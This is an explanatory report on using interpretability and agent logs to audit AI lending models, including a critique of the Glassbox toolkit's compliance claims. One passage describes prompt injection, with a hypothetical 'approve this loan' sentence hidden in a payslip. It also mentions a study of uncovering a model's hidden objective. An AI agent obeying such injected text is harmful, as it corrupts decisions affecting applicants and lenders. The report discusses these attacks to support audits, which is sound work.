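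The 73.2% figure overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. About a third of the circuits had ten connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, so many of the statements differed because the circuits differed in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which part of the model was responsible. Holding the output measure constant helped more than holding any other single choice constant, but it lowered the original flip rate only to 59.4%.

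At equal sizes, the circuits led to more consistent statements than random circuits did, so they weren't meaningless. But the study covers only one small model and one task, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for a lending model.

Mahale proposes that a developer list every defensible setting, citing a source for each, then run them all and report the modal share, which is the share that agreed. The developer would file a claim based on a circuit only if that share reached a level fixed in advance. The result in the study was far below even the loosest level it considered, 80%. For the bus driver, two search methods, two kinds of replacement, two output measures and three altered figures make 24 combinations. If heads A and B ranked highest in 20 of them, the modal share would be 83%.

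A developer could raise the share by listing only settings that resemble each other, so the reviewer should add some of her own. The share measures only stability, so it can't replace the other checks.

### Logs for agents

An agent is a system in which a language model plans several steps and uses tools such as databases or email. A lending agent might read an application, order a credit report, look up the value of the house and then decide.

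Suppose the valuation tool returned the price of a different house, and the agent refused the loan because the collateral seemed too weak. A trace of the final step could correctly show that the low value raised the refusal score without revealing that the address was wrong. The analyst would see that mistake in a log of the address sent to the tool and the price it returned.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, expect that compliance for agents will depend on being able to reconstruct inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. They also describe prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a web page or document as an instruction. In a test they cite, such attacks succeeded in about a quarter of 1,054 cases against an agent that used GPT-4. If an applicant hid a sentence such as "approve this loan" in a payslip, an investigator would need the payslip exactly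 as the agent read it.

For each approval, the log should record the loan officer's name, the time, what the officer could see, how long it was on screen and whether the officer changed anything. A name and a time alone are not enough, because people who approve hundreds of steps a day may stop reading what they approve.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use "decision–action lineage" for the complete chain from the source data, through the model's inference and recommendation, to the decision, the action and its effects. The chain includes an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Separate entries matter because different systems or people may recommend a refusal, decide to refuse and send the letter.

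Another reason to begin with the log is that tracing the model's internals takes much more computation. If an agent calls a model of the size considered earlier 40 times, replacing each of its 1,024 heads, one at a time, at every call would take about 41,000 runs. The analyst would also need the log to give the model the same text at each step, because a database queried again tomorrow may return a different price.

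A log contains everything the model read before it acted, but it doesn't show which passage led to the action. To find out, the investigator can rerun the suspect step without a given passage and see whether the action changes. If the cause is still unclear, she can trace the model's internals for that one step.

### Proposals for audits that use internals

Several groups want audits to make more use of models' internals. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets eight requirements. In the process they cover, experts in the field where the model is used define the property that matters, and technical auditors find and validate the circuits. Someone then translates the result and estimates how much it covers, and the auditors check that any correction lasts and has no side effects.

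The paper concludes that current methods fail on two of the eight: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully into the field's concepts with a measure of coverage. The translation problem is more serious for a lender, which can't cite attention heads in a notice.

Lan and colleagues want continuous public review on a shared platform, where researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed experiments. Practices that held up would become guidelines. The platform would also track which claims depend on which experiments, so if someone later discredited a method, a bank could find the audit files that relied on it. The bank couldn't post its customers' applications or its supplier's weights, so the public could review its method but not its evidence. Lan and colleagues warn against trusting such a system before people have tested it, and against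 treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose relying on private buyers instead. Certification bodies could repeat standard interventions on each new version of a model, insurers could use the results to assess risk, and customers could require the results in contracts. The paper acknowledges that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't exist at scale. It also warns of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive explanations that fail under scrutiny.

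The proposal gives the example of a regulator who uses traceable circuits to confirm that a model's rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. This overstates what tracing can confirm, because a rule such as the one on employment gaps could violate those norms even if the model has no circuit for race. Contracts are the most realistic part of the proposal, because a bank can already ask for access and specified experiments.

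Critics reply that the field is too immature for any of this. Seth and Sankarapu, who also co-wrote the proposal about private buyers, set out the objection in their 2026 paper. Current tools struggle with large models, some methods for extracting features did worse than simple probes, and researchers at Google DeepMind have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more modest goals. Because Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this, they propose a voluntary pilot, not a legal requirement. To support their proposal, they cite a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's internals or training data. If the pilot can't produce repeatable evidence, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

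The critics are right to object to mandatory use, because if a law required every lender to file a circuit, the filings would vary with the analyst's settings. Their objection is weaker when a developer volunteers a record of one intervention on one decision, because the value of that experiment doesn't depend on whether researchers can map the rest of the model.

### A product that promises regulator-ready reports

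Glassbox is an open-source toolkit that Mahale developed as a master's research project. The user supplies a prompt, a "correct" next word and an "incorrect" one. The software uses attribution patching to estimate which attention heads favour the correct word, grades the circuit and puts the result into a draft of the Annex IV technical file.

The grade rests mainly on a score called F1, which combines sufficiency S with comprehensiveness C, the share of the effect that disappears when the circuit is disabled:

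F1 = 2SC ÷ (S + C)

For GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary, the documentation reports 80.0% sufficiency, 37.2% comprehensiveness and an F1 of 48.8%. It lists this as a C, although its own scale gives a D to anything below 50%. Glassbox's website shows an F1 of 0.89 and "Grade A · Compliant" for the same model and what appears to be the same sentence. Even perfect sufficiency would give an F1 of only 0.54 with comprehensiveness of 37.2%.

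The credit test in the documentation uses one sentence about an applicant with a credit score of 620 and treats "approved" as the correct continuation. A high F1 on this test would mean that a few heads account for most of the model's preference for "approved" over "denied". It wouldn't mean that the preference is accurate or fair, or that it holds for other applicants. A model could get an A even if it refused everyone from one neighbourhood through a single, easily identified head.

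Annex IV requires documentation of the whole lending system, including its purpose, data, design and tests. An analyst can't learn from tracing attention heads where the training data came from or how the bank will monitor its decisions, so someone at the company has to supply that information. The circuit could at most support a sentence or two about the model's general logic.

Glassbox's documentation is much more cautious than its advertising. It describes the reports as drafts that responsible people must review and complete, and states that each grade comes from a single prompt and that no EU regulatory body has endorsed the thresholds. When the model is available only through an interface, the toolkit instead runs behavioural tests, which the documentation says can't reveal the model's internal causes.

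Another Glassbox page, for an earlier version, advertises reports "Accepted by EU notified bodies" but doesn't name any, and such acceptance would be of little use to a lender anyway. Point 2(d) of Annex IV concerns training data, but the page claims that it requires circuit-level documentation.

Mahale's own study, which used different software on the same small model and task, is a further reason for caution.

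Some of the toolkit's features would still help with an audit file. It can keep a log that makes later alterations detectable, and one of its checks rejects samples of fewer than 20. A bank could use these features and leave out the grades. Before paying anyone for a regulator-ready report, the bank should ask which authority has accepted one, for what system, and whether the authority relied on the circuit or only on the rest of the file.
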